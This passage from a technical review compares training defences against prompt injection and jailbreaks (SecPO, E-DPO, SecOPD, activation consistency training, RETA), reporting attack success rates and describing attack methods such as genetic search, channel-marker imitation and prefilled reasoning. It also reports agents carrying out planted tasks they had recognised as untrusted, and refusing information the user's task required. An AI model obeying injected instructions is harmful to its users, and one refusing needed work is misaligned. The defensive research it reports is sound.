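SecPO's advantage over DPO was smaller against attackers with access to Llama's weights. After adversarial training, a gradient-based search succeeded 8.7% of the time against DPO and 5.8% against SecPO. An attack that imitates the markers separating the prompt's channels succeeded 9.7% of the time against DPO and 10.6% against SecPO.

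### Agent tasks and the attacks that remain

All the training examples were plain text tasks, but the protection carried over to agents. On the AgentDojo cases where the genetic search broke Meta-SecAlign 78.8% of the time, it broke the SecPO model in seven of 80 cases (8.8%), so the true rate for such cases could be anywhere from about 4% to 17%. The search succeeded nine times against GPT-5.5 in the same test. On DTaP, the benchmark whose fixed injections Meta-SecAlign handled badly, the attack success rate fell from 45.9% to 7.6%. For the injections closest in subject to the user's task, it fell from 55.1% to 12.3%.

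Without an attack, the SecPO model completed 90.7% of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 89.7% for the undefended Qwen. Both completed 71.7% of the tasks in AgentDyn, a benchmark in which an agent has to change its plans according to what it reads, so a model that ignored its data would do badly.

The training even protected against instructions written onto images. An adaptive attack succeeded in 77% to 100% of cases against Meta-SecAlign, depending on the attacker's goal, but never succeeded against the SecPO model in 1,600 attempts per case.

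Chen and colleagues examined the 147 successful attacks on AgentDojo and DTaP. Many presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, the user asked the model to repair a programming environment, and a project file listed among the requirements an unrelated piece of code that used MD5, a weak hash function. The model made the repair and also met the unrelated requirement. In 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, the model also finished the user's task, so the user might not notice anything wrong.

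The attacks that still worked on AgentDojo also cost more to find. The median successful attack took 53 attempts and $2.56 against Meta-SecAlign, and 96 attempts and $13.20 against SecPO. An attacker seeking bank details would still pay $13, so the higher cost deters only attacks with a small payoff.

### E-DPO and the limits of refusal

SecPO's change of reference has a precedent in work on jailbreaks. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, objected that the KL penalty ties a model to a reference that may answer harmful requests. Taking the harm out of a forbidden request usually leaves nothing to answer, so there is no clean prompt to use. They instead ran the reference policy on a safer version of the request, $x_{\text{safe}}$, which adds an instruction to respond responsibly. Their method, E-DPO, uses the margin

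$$m_{\text{E-DPO}} = \beta\,\big(g_{\text{safe}}(y_w) - g_{\text{safe}}(y_l)\big), \qquad g_{\text{safe}}(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x_{\text{safe}})$$

for harmful requests and the ordinary DPO margin for the rest. As with SecPO, this changes the weight on each pair's gradient and leaves its direction alone.

On the jailbreak benchmark HarmBench, attacks succeeded 42.0% of the time against DPO and 37.0% against E-DPO. On AdvBench, the rates were 28.4% and 20.9%. The two models' scores on MT-Bench, a ten-point chat test, differed by only 0.2. These gains are much smaller than SecPO's. One likely reason is that E-DPO wasn't combined with adversarial training. Another is that an unsafe reference policy may answer a harmful request even when the prompt asks it to be responsible, whereas removing an injection removes the whole attack.

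Su and colleagues also give a statistical argument that no amount of preference training can rule out jailbreaks. It has four steps:

1. A model trained on a large body of text containing harmful material learns to reproduce some of it.
2. For a given harmful subject, each wording of the request leads to some probability distribution over possible answers. Picture each distribution as a point in a space, part of which counts as harmful.
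3. An attacker can reword the request but not change its subject, and rewording moves the point by at most a fixed distance.
4. When there are many possible answers, the space has many dimensions, and most points lie within a short distance of any region of reasonable size. The harmful region is therefore usually within reach.

The result is a lower bound on the probability that a jailbreak exists. Preference training can reduce that probability by moving the points away from the harmful region, but under these assumptions can't reduce it to zero.

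The third step is the easiest to doubt because it assumes that some wording leads to any harmful point that is near enough, and real prompts may not reach every point in the neighbourhood. The bound also concerns whether a jailbreak exists, not how long an attacker would need to find it. The argument is general enough to apply equally to models trained with RLHF, so it is no reason to prefer another method to DPO.

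### SecOPD: feedback on every token

Three of the *SecPO* researchers also helped develop a method that does not use preference pairs. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) point out that a model under attack often answers the user's question correctly and then adds the sentence the attacker wanted. DPO handles such a response badly, because marking it as preferred rewards the added sentence and marking it as rejected penalises the correct answer.

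Their method, secure on-policy distillation (SecOPD), lets the model write its own response $z$ to an injected prompt. The original, undefended model then reads the clean prompt and gives a probability to every token of that response. Each token receives the score

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z_t \mid x_{\text{clean}}, z_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid x_{\text{inj}}, z_{<t}),$$

and training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. For example, if a token that begins the attacker's sentence has a probability of 0.9 on the injected prompt and 0.001 on the clean one, its score is −6.8. A token in the correct answer that has a probability of 0.8 on both prompts scores zero.

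Peng and colleagues used SecOPD to train Qwen3.6-27B on simple injections like Meta-SecAlign's. A trained attacker succeeded 9.0% of the time against the resulting model, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign and 61.2% against a version trained with the reinforcement-learning method GRPO. The SecOPD model averaged 88.1% over seven tests of usefulness, the same as the undefended model, while the GRPO version averaged 83.1%. Static attacks on AgentDojo succeeded about equally often against SecOPD (4.7%) and Meta-SecAlign (5.5%).

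SecOPD also had an odd side effect. In 20 of 46 mathematics problems that the undefended model solved and the SecOPD model didn't, the SecOPD model switched to an unrelated problem or garbled its final answer. Only four of the 46 failures involved faulty reasoning.

However, when Chen and colleagues tested the same recipe against a different attacker, the genetic search, the ASR@800 was 86.7%. Retraining SecOPD on their harder injections reduced this to 34.4%. The next table compares three losses on those injections, all with Qwen3.6-27B.

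| Loss | Genetic search, ASR@800 | Trained attacker, ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.9% | 6.5% |
| SecOPD | 34.4% | 0.4% |
| SecPO | 13.3% | 1.8% |

SecPO did best against the search, and SecOPD did best against the trained attacker. The comparison is rough because SecOPD is meant for models that reason before answering, and these tests had the reasoning switched off. Still, DPO came last in both columns, which is some evidence that its loss is part of the problem.

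### Activation consistency training

A developer can also train the model's internal states instead of its responses. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, pair each clean prompt with an adversarial version of it. The two prompts end in the same few tokens, typically about six, which mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. Activation consistency training (ACT) minimises the difference between the hidden states at those tokens, summed over every layer $k$ and shared position $t$:

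$$\ell_{\text{ACT}} = \sum_{k,\,t} \big\lVert h_\theta(x_{\text{adv}})_{k,t} - h_{\text{ref}}(x_{\text{clean}})_{k,t} \big\rVert^2$$

If the states match, the model should begin its response as it would for the clean prompt. For a jailbreak, the clean prompt is the plain harmful request, which a model is more likely to refuse.

The table compares ACT with supervised fine-tuning on the undefended model's responses to the clean prompts. Shah and colleagues trained a new attacker against every version of each model, giving it eight attempts per prompt injection and 40 per jailbreak.

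| Model | Injection, undefended | Injection, fine-tuned | Injection, ACT | Jailbreak, undefended | Jailbreak, fine-tuned | Jailbreak, ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 81% | 63% | 100% | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96% | 94% | 59% | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100% | 57% | 37% | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 91% | 43% | 50% | 97% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100% | 98% | 96% | 88% | 57% | 33% |

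ACT worked much better against jailbreaks than against prompt injections, although the attackers had fewer attempts at the injections. Even there, most models remained easy to attack, and ACT hardly protected Gemma.

The jailbreak result is also relevant to shallow refusal. Shah and colleagues used a kind of prefilling, replacing the defended models' reasoning with reasoning from the undefended model that concluded in favour of helping. The ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, though their training included no examples of this, while most of the fine-tuned models complied.

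They compared ACT with SecAlign's DPO recipe on Qwen3-8B, using only static attacks. On three benchmarks, the attacks succeeded 21%, 57% and 50% of the time after DPO, and less than 3% of the time after ACT. They caution that the comparison is unfair to SecAlign, which was designed for models that don't reason before answering. The training pairs may also have been poor. The rejected responses were the undefended model's outputs on injected prompts, and that model ignores many injections. Some pairs may therefore have contrasted two correct answers, like the pairs of two refusals that did damage in the earlier experiment.

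ACT somewhat reduces general ability. Qwen3-8B's score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 80.3% to 76.8% after training against injections and to 75.0% after training against jailbreaks.

### Reasoning about the user's task

An agent could also check its own actions before taking them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* proposes RETA, which trains an agent to write a short check after reading any tool output. The agent identifies any text meant to redirect it and confirms that its next action follows from the user's request alone. An attacker can't change the user's request by rewording an injection, so this check should be harder to evade than a filter for suspicious wording.

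Reinforcement learning first trains an attacker model against the undefended agent, with an extra reward for strategies unlike those it has already used. The agent then trains on the successful attacks, with rewards for ignoring the planted task, completing the user's task and reasoning properly.

On AgentDojo, six adaptive attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time on average against RETA with Qwen3-4B, compared with 12.5% for Meta-SecAlign and 32.1% for the undefended model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 3.8%, 5.0% and 14.2%. Each attack ran on only 40 cases, so RETA's lead over Meta-SecAlign on Llama is three successful attacks out of 240. These attacks were also much weaker than those in the *SecPO* paper, which succeeded against the undefended Llama nearly every time, though on text tasks.

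Under attack, the Qwen agent with RETA completed the user's task 55.8% of the time, compared with 69.2% for Meta-SecAlign. Some failures came from excessive caution, such as refusing to use information that the user's task required. In others, the agent's reasoning correctly identified the planted task as untrusted, but the agent carried it out anyway.

The variety of the training attacks mattered most. When the agent trained only on fixed attacks, the genetic search succeeded in 50.0% of cases. Training on attacks from the first stage reduced this to 17.5%, and adding the reasoning and the full set of rewards reduced it to 7.5%.

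### Training on found attacks is still an average

Each step of adversarial training searches for attacks, then takes an ordinary gradient step on the average loss over the attacks found. Attacks that the search misses don't affect that average. Suppose three wordings in a million still work on some prompt. A search that tries 240 at random has a 0.07% chance of finding one of them, so the training loss will almost always be low despite them. A real search is better than random, but it tends towards the kinds of attack that succeeded before, and a different attacker may try other kinds.

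Training on stronger attacks can make a model more vulnerable to other attacks. In a pilot experiment, *Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* added attacks found by reinforcement learning to the training data of Qwen3-4B. The model learned to resist the two templates that most of these attacks followed, but the success rate of a family of attacks absent from the training data rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The SecPO experiments showed a smaller effect of the same kind. Static attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time when Qwen3.6-27B trained with DPO on the harder injections, compared with 2.9% when it trained on the simple ones.

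Chen and colleagues guarded against this by testing with attack methods they hadn't used in training, so their results are much stronger evidence than a test on the training attack would be. But they tested three main adaptive attacks, each with a limited budget, and SecOPD's results show how much the choice of attack can matter.

None of these methods comes with a certificate, meaning a proof that no attack in a stated set can succeed. Even a perfect test score applies only to the attacks tested. The SecPO model resisted all 949 static attacks on AgentDojo, which puts its failure rate on similar attacks below about 0.4%, but the genetic search still broke it in seven of 80 cases from the same benchmark.

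Chen and colleagues released their models and a version of the genetic search that uses cheaper attacker and judge models, so further testing is affordable. Running this version on the 80 AgentDojo cases, with up to 800 attempts per case, costs less than $200.
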